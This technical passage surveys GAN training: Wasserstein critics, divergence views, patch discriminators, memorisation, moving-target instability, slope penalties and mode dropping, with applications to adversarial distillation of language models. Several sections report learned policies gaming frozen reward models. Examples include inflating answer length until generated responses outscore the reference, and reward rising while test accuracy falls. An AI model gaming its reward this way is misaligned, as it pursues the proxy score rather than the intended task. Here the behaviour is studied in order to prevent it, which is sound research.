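Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested how close a real critic comes to the ideal one. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, few enough for an exact calculation, and found a Wasserstein distance of 41.21. They then trained a critic on the same sets for 300,000 updates, using a popular version of the method that penalises slopes other than 1. In ordinary training, the critic typically gets ten updates or fewer before the generator changes again. They divided the critic's estimate by the steepest slope they measured, to correct for violations of the slope limit, and the result was about a tenth of the true distance. This correction can shrink the estimate too much if the critic is too steep in only one place. But the corrected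 estimate was also too small in a simple two-dimensional test with eight clusters of points, where the true distance at the end of training was 6.9 times the estimate.

A different method, the c-transform, estimates the distance between two batches of pictures very accurately. When Stanczuk and colleagues used it to train a generator on photographs of celebrities, the generated faces were blurry. Training with the critic that has the slope penalty produced realistic faces, even though that critic estimates the distance inaccurately.

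Part of the trouble is that batches are far too small to estimate the Wasserstein distance accurately. Even two samples of 10,000 points from the same 20-dimensional normal distribution are far apart, and Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolate that an error of 0.1 would take more than 10^20 points. At ordinary batch sizes, a batch of copies of the average face is closer to a batch of real faces than a second batch of real faces is, so minimising the distance between batches favours blurry faces. Larger batches alone would probably not fix this. Stanczuk and colleagues also tried a smoothed variant of the Wasserstein distance that needs only about 500 points in the same 20-dimensional test, and the generated faces stayed blurry. They blame the pixel-by-pixel comparison of images, which puts two photographs of one person in different lighting far apart.

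Elnekave and Weiss (2025), in *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?*, reached a different conclusion. Their generators choose from M fixed noise lists and so can produce at most M pictures, which let them calculate the exact Wasserstein distance to a training set of N pictures. They also wrote an algorithm that minimises this distance directly. With 10,000 generated pictures and 70,000 real faces, a GAN produced sharp faces at a distance of about 18,200. Direct minimisation reached about 7,690, but its faces were blurred. The blur occurs because, as they proved, when M is smaller than N, every generated picture at a minimum is a weighted average of at least N/M training pictures, here at least seven.

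The two papers agree up to this point. Elnekave and Weiss then replaced the critic with a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. With this critic, ordinary adversarial training came close to the exact minimum on three sets of 1,000 small pictures. The generator produced blurred averages when M was 64 and copied the training pictures when M equalled N. Alternating updates can therefore minimise the Wasserstein distance quite well. Successful image GANs reach a different solution because their critics are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

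Suppose a critic scores every small patch of a picture and averages the scores. Its average over a set of pictures is then its average over all their patches, so the largest gap in average score it can produce between real and generated pictures is the largest gap it can produce between their patches. Elnekave and Weiss conclude that such a GAN does minimise a Wasserstein distance, but one between patches rather than whole pictures.

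This may explain part of what Stanczuk and colleagues found. The maximum over a restricted set of critics can't exceed the maximum over all critics, so a convolutional critic would underestimate the distance between whole pictures. The convolutional restriction can't explain the result of the two-dimensional test, which has no patches, so the slope penalty or the critic's training must also reduce accuracy somewhat.

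### Is the generator's loss a divergence?

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018) argues in *GANs beyond divergence minimization* that the common generator losses are not divergences, even when the discriminator is optimal. The discriminator is fixed during the generator's step, so the generator minimises the average of a function of the discriminator's scores. A divergence is at its minimum when the two distributions match, and an optimal discriminator then returns 0.5 everywhere. But the common generator losses keep falling as the scores rise past 0.5 towards 1.

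In the three-answer example, twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.138 when the generator gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the generator then moves all its probability to B while the discriminator's scores stay fixed, the value function plus log 4 falls from 0.138 to −0.352. This can't be twice the divergence, because no divergence is negative. Twice the divergence has actually risen to 0.549, which is the value we would get by retraining the discriminator.

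The divergence view can be defended on the grounds that the generator uses only the slope of its loss. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* proves that, for every f-divergence, this slope equals the slope of the divergence if the discriminator is optimal. With the discriminator's scores fixed, the loss is like a tangent to the divergence at the current generator. It is a good guide for short steps, but a long step can take it below zero, although a divergence is never negative. In the paper's test on a GAN simple enough to track the generator's parameters, the original loss led to the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the non-saturating loss to the minimum of the softened reverse KL. But the paper claims only approximate minimisation, because real discriminators are never quite optimal and their limited form can make training converge to the wrong point.

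The divergence view holds in the ideal case, but experiments suggest it is a poor guide to what works. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained generators on CIFAR-10 with losses that are true divergences when the discriminator is optimal, such as the distance of the scores from 0.5. The generators were scored by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated pictures through the features of a pretrained classifier; lower is better. Most of the losses, old and new, scored between 55 and 68. The non-saturating loss scored 57.7 and the original loss 90.5, while a few of the new losses failed, with scores above 400. Each result comes from a single short run, so small differences mean little, but the true divergences had no visible advantage.

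*Many Paths to Equilibrium* reports an experiment on the parallel-lines example, in which the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the generator no useful gradient. A GAN trained with the non-saturating loss still moved its line onto the data. In related tests, 100 discriminator updates per generator step gave worse results than one, five or ten, although more updates should bring the discriminator closer to its optimum.

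Limiting the discriminator's slope seems to matter more than the formula. Stanczuk and colleagues also found, on a small task, that this limit improved both the original GAN and the Wasserstein GAN. In terms of the F-distance, the choice of F may matter more than the choice of φ.

### What the architecture lets the discriminator see

Isola (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*, presents the patch discriminator as a deliberate reduction in capacity. It judges each overlapping square of a picture separately. Isola's example is a generator that turns labelled plans into pictures of building façades, judged on squares of 1×1, 16×16 and 70×70 pixels and on the whole picture. A discriminator that sees one pixel at a time can check colours but not edges or textures. Larger squares let it check windows, but not whether the building as a whole makes sense. The patch discriminator needs fewer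 parameters, though, and works on pictures of any size. On their small pictures, Elnekave and Weiss also found that patch critics gave sharp detail without overall structure, and that larger patches captured more of the layout.

Many discriminators instead end with a layer that gives every location its own weights, so their scores can depend on whether features such as eyes are in the right place. Elnekave and Weiss proved that a Wasserstein GAN with this kind of critic minimises an upper bound on the patch distance at each location. But the score is still a sum of local scores. Suppose half the people in the reference photographs have two blue eyes, half have two brown eyes, and no patch covers both eyes. A generator that picked the colour of each eye independently would get the same average score as the photographs, although half its faces would have mismatched eyes.

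Elnekave and Weiss's measurements on full-sized GANs fit this account. They compared patches from generated and real faces at each location, using an approximation to the Wasserstein distance. The distance was between 0.033 and 0.058 for two GAN architectures, 0.099 for the blurred pictures from direct minimisation, and 0.145 for photographs of animal faces. Real convolutional networks have larger and less sharply bounded patches than the theorems assume. The proofs also don't cover the non-saturating loss, though the researchers observed similar behaviour with it.

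Another way to restrict a discriminator is to give it only the features that a frozen, pretrained network computes from a picture or text. The discriminator then always gives the same score to two outputs with the same features. The pretraining determines which differences between outputs remain in the features. For example, a network trained to name the animal in a photograph will probably keep the texture of fur but may discard the number of whiskers.

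Suppose answers A and B differ in one digit, and the features don't capture that digit. A generator that gave the wrong answer A 90% of the time and C 10% would then have a distance of zero from the reference data. The FID can miss differences in the same way, because it also relies on the features of a pretrained network. Chi and colleagues' discriminator starts from a pretrained language model too, but training keeps updating its parameters, so it could in principle learn to detect the digit.

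A discriminator that can detect more errors is not always better. Stanczuk and colleagues cite an argument that an unconstrained discriminator can tell generated samples from real ones by errors too small for people to see. The generator's training would then focus on removing those errors.

### Does the discriminator memorise the reference data?

If the reference set is large enough, Theorem 3.1 implies that no discriminator in the class can treat its training examples very differently, on average, from new ones. With a smaller set, a discriminator can memorise its training examples. *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, a forum post, discusses a test from the 2018 paper on BigGAN, a large image generator. The BigGAN team tested discriminators trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, on both training and held-out photographs. The discriminators classified more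 than 98% of the training photographs as real, but only 50–55% of the held-out ones. The team concluded that the discriminator memorises the training set. They considered this acceptable because they saw its role as to "distill the training data" and give the generator a useful signal.

An acceptance rate near 50% is odd for a held-out set of only real photographs. A discriminator that recognised realism in general should have accepted nearly all of them, and one that accepted only memorised pictures should have rejected nearly all. According to the post, the network may behave more or less arbitrarily on pictures it has no experience of. A perfect generator would also bring the acceptance rate for held-out photographs down to about half, but it would do the same for the training photographs, so the gap between the two rates is good evidence of overfitting.

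The evidence against memorisation is weaker and comes from a larger dataset, JFT-300M, which has about 300 million pictures. BigGAN's training tended to collapse on ImageNet but stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on JFT-300M. A commenter on the post calculated that even 500,000 steps would be only about 3.4 passes through JFT-300M, which makes it unlikely that the discriminator memorised individual pictures. The commenter also doubted that the BigGAN team had repeated the held-out test on JFT-300M, so no known measurement supports this argument.

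Elnekave and Weiss's experiments show how memorisation can reach the generator. With the fully connected critic, the generator reproduced its training pictures without ever receiving them as input, so the critic's gradients must have carried enough detail to rebuild them. Another generator, trained with a convolutional discriminator on 70,000 faces, produced faces that were not copies of any training picture, so a search for copied faces would have found nothing. However, its patches closely matched training patches at the same location, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical apart from overall brightness.

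## Why must the discriminator keep training alongside the generator?

A discriminator's scores are reliable only for outputs like the ones it trained on. The generator changes in whatever way raises its score, so it soon produces outputs unlike those, and some of them score highly without resembling real data. Retraining the discriminator on these outputs with the label 0 lowers their scores. However, this also changes the scores that the generator is trying to raise, and the two networks can cycle instead of converging.

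### What a frozen discriminator rewards

A generator trained against fixed scores gets the highest average reward by always giving the highest-scoring output. In the three-answer example, the generator starts with 80% A (wrong) and 20% B (correct). If the discriminator keeps retraining, the generator settles at 55.6% A and 44.4% B. If the discriminator is frozen, the generator ends up always answering B, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence rises from 0.069 to 0.274. B happens to be correct, but a generator that started with too many B's would end up always answering A, which is wrong.

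Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to a weight β times the KL divergence between the two. The best policy for a fixed reward R then gives each output a probability proportional to p_start · e^(R/β). Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score under the relativistic loss is the log density ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. With that score as the reward, the best policy is proportional to

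p_start · (p_data / p_start)^(1/β)

For β = 1, this is the reference distribution itself, apart from outputs that the starting model never gives. In the example it yields 55.6% A and 44.4% B, exactly where retraining ends up. So a frozen discriminator could be enough if its scores were exact and β were 1. But Chi and colleagues used β = 0.001, which raises the density ratio to the thousandth power. An error of 0.01 in the score then multiplies an output's probability by e^10, or about 22,000. (GRPO rescales the rewards, so the effective β in their runs was different.)

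### Experiments with frozen discriminators

Chi and colleagues tested what happens when the discriminator stops training. They trained a student on GPT-5-Chat's answers for one pass, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes. Then they froze the discriminator and resumed training the student with the discriminator as the reward. After about 300 steps the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher averaged about 330 on the main test set. They saw no such jump at any point in the run when the discriminator kept training alongside the student, although the average answer from their 14-billion-parameter student still grew from 322 tokens to 439.

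*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) provides the most informative comparison because its discriminator is simple enough to inspect. The discriminator is a logistic regression on eight features of a response: another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of five topics, and its length. The regression also uses the squares and products of these features. The reference data were 4,000 GPT-5.1 responses written for either adults or children, and the generator was a 3-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on those responses.

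The first discriminator gave length a positive weight for both audiences. The table compares Wiliński and colleagues' results from freezing it with those from repeatedly refitting it on recent outputs. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reference response scores higher than a randomly chosen generated one, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the start (tokens) | 574 | 553 |
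| Average length at the end (tokens) | 1,480 | 648 |
| AUC at the last evaluation | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Wins against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The reference responses averaged 532 tokens. An AUC of 0.076 means the generated responses nearly always outscored the reference responses they were supposed to imitate. The model had won 79.0% of comparisons after SFT alone, so training against the frozen discriminator made it worse. The win rates come from a single AI judge and exclude ties.

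Retraining the discriminator removes the generator's reward for writing long responses. Suppose 6% of reference responses and 2% of generated ones are longer than 1,000 tokens. If the discriminator can measure only length, its optimal score for a long response is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75. Once the generator has learned to write long responses half the time, the optimal score falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.50), or about 0.11. The score falls because a long response is more likely to be a generated one when the generator writes more of them.

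Refitting the discriminator mattered much less when Wiliński and colleagues removed the length feature. The frozen discriminator gave a win rate of 83.7%, and the refitted one 84.6%. The frozen run with all eight features also did not drift to extreme lengths when it started from the original model instead of the SFT model. Removing the length feature therefore worked about as well as retraining. It is easy to remove one of eight named features, but nobody can go through a neural discriminator's features and delete the bad ones.

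Learned rewards for mathematics can fail in the same way. *Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one updated alongside the policy. Around step 120, the policy's reward from the fixed model jumped to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on test problems fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%.

### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) presents the smallest example of the moving-target problem, the Dirac-GAN. The reference data are always 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always returns it. The discriminator also has one parameter, ψ, and is a straight line through zero, D(x) = ψx. A high score means "generated", the reverse of the usual convention.

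With the Wasserstein loss, the discriminator tries to raise the gap D(θ) − D(0) = ψθ and the generator tries to lower it. The slope of ψθ is ψ with respect to θ, and θ with respect to ψ. If both networks take a step of size h at the same time,

θ becomes θ − hψ, and ψ becomes ψ + hθ

The equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where neither network can improve its objective by changing its own parameter. The squared distance from it is θ² + ψ². After one step this becomes (θ − hψ)² + (ψ + hθ)². The cross terms, −2hθψ and +2hθψ, cancel and leave (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²). Unless the pair is already at equilibrium, every step therefore takes it further away.

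The left half of this table starts from θ = 1 and ψ = 0 with h = 0.5, so the squared distance grows by a quarter at each step. The right half adds a penalty explained below.

| Step | θ | ψ | Squared distance | θ, with penalty | ψ, with penalty | Squared distance, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
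| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 1.95 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 | 2.44 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 | 3.05 | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 6 | −1.83 | 0.69 | 3.81 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.18 |

The generator moves towards 0 at first. But the discriminator's slope keeps growing as long as θ is positive, so it pushes the generator hardest just as θ reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. The slope starts to shrink only once θ is negative.

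Smaller steps only slow the outward spiral. With h = 0.01 the squared distance takes about 6,900 steps to double, but it never falls. *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities* (2018) derives the same factor for part of a similar game and notes that this factor rules out convergence under any schedule of step sizes. Most GANs update the networks in turn, which stops the spiral if the steps are not too large, but Mescheder and colleagues found that the pair then circles the equilibrium without getting closer.

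The table leaves out the limit on a Wasserstein critic's slope. Mescheder and colleagues prove that even with this limit, training generally does not converge if the critic gets a fixed number of updates per generator step. The best slope jumps from −1 to 1 when θ changes sign, and a few small updates are not enough to change the critic's slope that much.

### Penalising the slope at the reference data

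The Dirac-GAN fails to settle because nothing pulls the discriminator's slope back to zero. If θ is exactly 0, ψ gets no update at all, so whatever slope is left over pushes a perfect generator away from the data. Mescheder and colleagues therefore charge the discriminator for having a slope at the reference data. Their penalty, known as R1, is

R1 = (γ/2) · E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²]

where ∇D(x) is the slope of the score with respect to the input and γ sets the strength. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so the penalty is γψ²/2, and the discriminator's update changes to ψ + h(θ − γψ).

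The right half of the table uses γ = 1. The pair still circles but now spirals inwards. After six steps θ is −0.42 and ψ is 0, which is the starting position shrunk to 42% and flipped to the other side. The same happens every six steps, so after 24 steps θ is about 0.03. With γ = 2 the circling disappears, and the generator approaches 0 without overshooting.

A related penalty, R2, measures the slope at the generator's outputs instead. Mescheder and colleagues prove that with either penalty, both simultaneous and alternating training converge for general GANs if they start close enough to equilibrium and take small enough steps. The proof also requires a generator that can match the data exactly and a discriminator that can detect any small departure from that match. It doesn't guarantee convergence from a random start. In their experiments on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on large pictures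 of celebrities, training without a penalty quickly collapsed to a few kinds of output, while training with R1 remained stable. R3GAN, a more recent image generator, uses both penalties.

The popular penalty that pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 does not make the Dirac-GAN converge, because the equilibrium needs a slope of 0. Yet the penalty has worked well for images, which Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge but do not explain. Failure in the Dirac-GAN is therefore a reason for caution about a method, but it doesn't show how the method will perform on real data.

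### Training on old outputs

The R1 penalty requires the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input, which doesn't exist for a sequence of discrete tokens. Researchers working on language models have instead stabilised the discriminator by training it on old generator outputs as well as new ones.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that could get a correct answer, a made-up answer or an unhelpful refusal. If the student switches from made-up answers to refusals, the discriminator's new batches contain only refusals. The discriminator can then lose its ability to detect made-up answers, and the student can return to them. Damani and colleagues also keep a buffer of recent outputs to prevent this kind of cycling.

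Ma and colleagues changed Chi and colleagues' method only by drawing half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student, covering about 16 steps. The student still trained only on its own new answers. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two students and three AI judges, with the same discriminator compute. In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new pairs fell below 50% once, compared with six times under the original method. Accuracy below 50% means the discriminator scored the student's answer above the teacher's in most pairs, as would happen if the student had found a temporary exploit.

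The pool also biases the reward, because the discriminator now compares the teacher with a mixture of present and past students. Suppose the teacher and the current student both give answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, but earlier students gave each answer half the time. An equal mixture of current and earlier students is then 65% A and 35% B. The best log-ratio scores are log(0.8/0.65) = 0.21 for A and log(0.2/0.35) = −0.56 for B, so the student learns to give A too often, even though it already matched the teacher. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate only if this bias is smaller than the reduction in random error. They assume that condition and do not measure it. A short pool keeps the bias small as long as the student changes slowly.

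### Equilibrium, minimum and stopping point

A divergence depends only on the generator, so it can reach its minimum before the two networks reach equilibrium. In the Dirac-GAN with the penalty, θ is exactly 0 at step 4, so the generator matches the data and every divergence between them is zero. But the discriminator still has a slope of 0.56, so the generator moves away again. The Wasserstein distance, which here is the absolute value of θ, falls from 1 to 0 and then rises to 0.42 by step 6, even though the two networks are converging to equilibrium. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 at every step except step 4.

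*Many Paths to Equilibrium* tests the same situation at a larger scale, using parallel lines. The Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed at its maximum as the generator's line approached the data, but the generator still reached the data because the non-saturating loss amplified the small slope of the nearly flat discriminator. The fit got worse in higher dimensions, and over 1,000 runs per setting, this GAN was the most sensitive to hyperparameters. Slope penalties made it more robust.

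The experiment rules out the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a guide to each step, but another distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, may well have fallen steadily.

In practice, training ends when someone decides to stop it, and the models may not be near an equilibrium or a minimum at that point. Chi and colleagues saved the student every 50 steps and, among the versions with answers of acceptable length, chose the one that scored highest with GPT-4o, a separate AI judge. Their reported results therefore depend on GPT-4o's scores as well as the discriminator's training. When Ma and colleagues reran the method, the discriminator still picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the student matched the teacher perfectly.

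### What is left of the signal at a match

When the generator matches the data distribution exactly, the best discriminator returns 0.5 for every output, and the generator has nothing left to correct. That discriminator can't be used to judge which answers are better. In the three-answer example, the wrong answer, the correct one and the better-explained one would all score 0.5.

A real discriminator never returns exactly 0.5 for everything, and GRPO amplifies its small errors by rescaling the scores within each group. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 0.500, 0.501, 0.501 and 0.506, with all the differences due to chance. After rescaling, these differences count as much as those between 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7. As the generator gets closer to a match, more of its training signal therefore comes from random errors.

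Scores near chance don't prove that the generated responses match the reference responses either. In the refitted run that started from SFT, Wiliński and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.52 at the start and 0.54 at the last evaluation. Over the same period, a separate measure of the gap between generated and reference responses, calculated on the same eight features, tripled from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The win rate rose from 79.0% to 85.8%, so the judge preferred the responses more often even though they had moved further from the reference data.

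### Keeping the two networks in balance

A discriminator guides the generator poorly if it is too weak and can fail to guide it at all if it is too strong. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) calls this a dilemma and reports that in Arjovsky and Bottou's frozen-generator test, the gradient from the original loss shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

Chi and colleagues found signs of both problems in language models. They normally train the discriminator during the student's SFT pass. Without this step, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test, slightly below the 49.2 it got from SFT alone and well below the 50.8 of the full method. They attribute this to the discriminator being too far behind the student to give useful feedback. Making the discriminator larger than the student did not help. For a 3-billion-parameter student, a 7-billion-parameter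 discriminator lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. For a 7-billion-parameter student, doubling the discriminator's size lowered it from 50.8 to 50.5, a difference small enough to be chance.

One remedy is to train the discriminator only when the generator is fooling it. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) does this for a model that plays chords in live interaction with a musician. The reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's score, and the discriminator trains only while the average reward is above 1.0. If every output got the same score, that score would have to be above 0.63, so the discriminator stays frozen until it classifies the generator's chords as real more often than not.

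## Why do adversarially trained generators leave out part of the data?

A generator trained on animal photographs that include lizards may never produce a lizard. Researchers call this mode dropping, or mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that only a generator that matches the whole reference distribution minimises the ideal criterion, so that criterion penalises mode dropping. The problem must therefore come from differences between real training and the ideal. A real discriminator usually scores each output alone, so the score does not depend on whether the rest of the batch looks the same. A discriminator of limited size can also fail to detect that a generator produces only a small set of outputs. The usual generator loss also penalises implausible outputs far more than missing ones.

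### Outputs that move together

When a generator produces two nearly identical pictures, the discriminator gives them nearly the same score and gradient, so the next generator step changes both in the same way. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) points out that nothing in this process pushes the two apart. Many outputs can end up at the single point that currently scores highest. The discriminator then learns to label that point as generated, and the outputs all move to another one. Goodfellow's tutorial shows an example in which the data form several clusters and the generator only ever produces one cluster at a time.

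Goodfellow suggests that generators may leave out data because of the order of optimisation. When the discriminator is fully optimised for each generator, the best generator matches the data. Reversing the order, so that the generator is fully optimised for each discriminator, makes it turn every noise input into the one output with the highest score. Alternating small steps do neither exactly, but Goodfellow thinks they often behave like the reversed order.

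A generator may leave out part of the data even if the discriminator is perfectly retrained. The original loss has no bad local minima when training adjusts the probability of each output directly, but an image generator moves its outputs instead. In *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) worked through the smallest case, with two reference points and two generated points. If both generated points lie on the first reference point, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.216. One of them has to cross a region with no data to reach the second reference point. A perfect discriminator can identify it as generated with certainty there, so the divergence rises to 0.347 before falling to zero on arrival. This rise keeps the generator stuck with two copies of the first reference point.

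Sun and colleagues count nⁿ − n! traps for n data points and n generated points. In each trap, every generated point lies on a data point, but at least two share the same one. Ten points of each kind already give almost 10 billion traps. This argument does not apply directly to language models trained with a reward, because their updates change the probabilities of texts rather than moving the texts.

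### The birthday paradox test

Arora and colleagues' theorem about short lists left open whether real training produces such generators. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested this with the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has a better than even chance of containing two with the same birthday. If a generator can produce N different pictures, all equally likely, the probability of at least one duplicate among s samples is about

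1 − e^(−s²/2N)

If a generator picks uniformly from N pictures, the probability that s samples include a repeat reaches one half when s is about 1.2 times the square root of N. Repeats in batches of a few hundred samples can therefore reveal that the generator is drawing from only about a hundred thousand pictures.

Generated pictures are almost never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. For each batch, a program picked out the 20 most similar pairs, which they then inspected by eye. When DCGAN, a convolutional GAN from 2015, was trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a batch of about 400 generated faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. They squared the batch size to estimate that the generator could produce fewer than about 160,000 different faces (the formula above gives about 115,000). For ALI, a GAN that also trains a network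 to turn pictures back into noise, it took batches of about 1,000 to find duplicates that often, which suggests about a million different faces.

Arora and Zhang compared the duplicates with the nearest training images and found them clearly different, so these generators had low variety but had not memorised the data. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 needed batches of only 50 images to produce duplicate cars or frogs, and batches of 500 to produce duplicate aeroplanes or birds.

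A generator would fail the test if it produced one picture 10% of the time, even if it never repeated any other, though Arora and Zhang would count that as a fault too. The test was inconclusive on photographs of bedrooms because the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted pictures with the same noise pattern. It also didn't work for variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator trained without a discriminator, because people couldn't tell whether two blurry faces were the same.

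Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with eight sizes of discriminator. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This fits the theorem, but they described it as a crude first test. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) later found a less regular pattern in *PacGAN*, where they checked batches of 1,024 faces from DCGANs with four sizes of discriminator. With the smallest discriminator, every batch contained a duplicate. With discriminators 4, 16 and 25 times as large, 42%, 86% and 65% of batches did, so a larger discriminator helped, but not steadily.

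### How much of the blame belongs to the generator's loss?

Arjovsky and Bottou attributed mode dropping to the non-saturating loss, −log D, because it penalises unrealistic outputs far more heavily than missing ones. Goodfellow disagreed, partly because GANs trained to minimise approximations of the forward KL still produced few kinds of output. This is fairly weak evidence, because a generator that learns only from its own samples has trouble finding missing outputs under any divergence. His stronger argument is that the reverse KL favours a generator that covers as many kinds of output as its capacity allows, yet GANs often produce fewer. He concluded that the training procedure is the main cause. The loss may still make mode dropping worse, but it can't explain why a generator drops kinds of output it could easily have fitted.

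### Showing the discriminator several outputs at once

Salimans and colleagues' remedy, minibatch discrimination, lets the discriminator compare each picture with the rest of its batch. The discriminator computes a list of features for each picture and measures how close they are to those of every other picture. It adds up these closeness values and uses the totals as extra features. The labels stay the same and each picture still gets its own score, but the discriminator is now more likely to judge a picture as generated if it has unusually close neighbours.

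PacGAN is simpler. Lin and colleagues join m pictures from the same source into a pack, and the discriminator gives each pack one score. Only the discriminator's first layer has to be larger. Comparing packs of reference data with packs of generated data doesn't change the ideal generator, but it does change the relative penalties for different errors.

In the three-answer example, the reference data contain A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. One generator never gives C but gives A and B in the right ratio to each other. Another gives C the correct 10% of the time but gives A 60% of the time and B 30%. The table shows, for each generator, the largest difference in average score between the reference data and the generator's output that any discriminator with scores between 0 and 1 could produce.

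| Answers in each pack | Generator that never gives C | Generator that gives A too often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The two generators are equally far from the data when judged on single answers. But packing makes the missing answer much easier to detect, because 34% of reference packs of four contain at least one C and none of the first generator's packs do. Packing penalises answers that are missing entirely or invented more heavily than small errors in proportion. It doesn't favour variety over plausibility, since a generator that replaced 10% of its answers with nonsense would have the same distances as the one that never gives C.

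Lin and colleagues tested this on stacked MNIST, a standard test for mode dropping. Each picture combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits, so researchers can count how many combinations a generator produces. In the main experiment, an ordinary DCGAN produced 79 of the 1,000 on average. With packs of two, it produced all 1,000 in each of ten runs. Both versions used the same generator loss, −log D, so the loss did not cause the dropping in this test.

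In a second experiment with much smaller networks, Lin and colleagues varied the pack size and the size of the discriminator relative to the generator. The table gives the average number of combinations over 50 runs.

| Pictures in each pack | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 488 |
| 2 | 485 | 841 |
| 4 | 667 | 820 |

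Doubling the size of the discriminator reduced mode dropping about as much as showing it two images at once, and doing both reduced it further. Generators therefore seem to drop modes partly because the discriminator is limited in size and partly because it scores each output separately.

Minibatch discrimination was less reliable, and Lin and colleagues found it unstable and sensitive to the setup. In the main experiment it produced only 25 combinations, fewer than the unmodified DCGAN, although its discriminator had about 11 times as many parameters. In the second experiment it did better than the unmodified DCGAN, producing 264 and 837 combinations.

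Packs of two also reduced duplicates among generated faces, though it is less clear why packing should help when a generator has many different outputs. If a generator can produce 160,000 different faces, only one pack in 160,000 would contain the same face twice, so the discriminator would rarely see one. Even so, the proportion of batches with a duplicate fell to 33%, 0%, 0% and 17% for the four discriminator sizes. Each figure comes from only 20 batches, but the drop is large at every size.

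### Comparing each output with a reference example

Sun and colleagues proved that a relativistic discriminator, which compares a reference example with a generated one, removes the traps. From any arrangement of generated points, there is a path to a perfect match along which the loss never rises. In the two-point case, the relativistic loss is 0.347 above its minimum when both generated points lie on the same reference point, and it stays at that value when one of them moves away. That point can therefore move to the other reference point without raising the loss.

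Training may still not find that path. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge. They added the slope penalties R1 and R2 and proved that, with either one, training converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium. In practice they needed both. On stacked MNIST, training with only R1 soon diverged under either the classic or the relativistic loss. With both penalties, the classic loss produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations and the relativistic loss produced all of them. The reverse KL between the generated and true proportions of the combinations was 0.927 with the classic loss and 0.078 with the relativistic loss.

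Chi and colleagues' language-model discriminator is also relativistic. But Sun and colleagues' result doesn't cover the student trained against it, because the student's updates change the probabilities of outputs instead of moving the outputs themselves.

Huang and colleagues used the new loss in R3GAN, an image generator with a modernised architecture. R3GAN produced all 1,000 combinations with a reverse KL of 0.029, while StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN from 2019, produced 940 with a reverse KL of 0.42. On photographs of faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 (lower is better), compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN's FID was 2.09, slightly better than the 2.23 of EDM, a diffusion model. EDM runs its network 79 times for each picture, while R3GAN runs its network once.

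Little of the improvement in those image scores came from the loss. Huang and colleagues started from a stripped-down StyleGAN2 with an FID of 12.46 on faces. Changing the loss lowered this only to 11.65, and changing the architecture then lowered it to 7.05. The final 2.75 came from longer, tuned training. They argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. They had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images.

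### Measuring quality and variety separately

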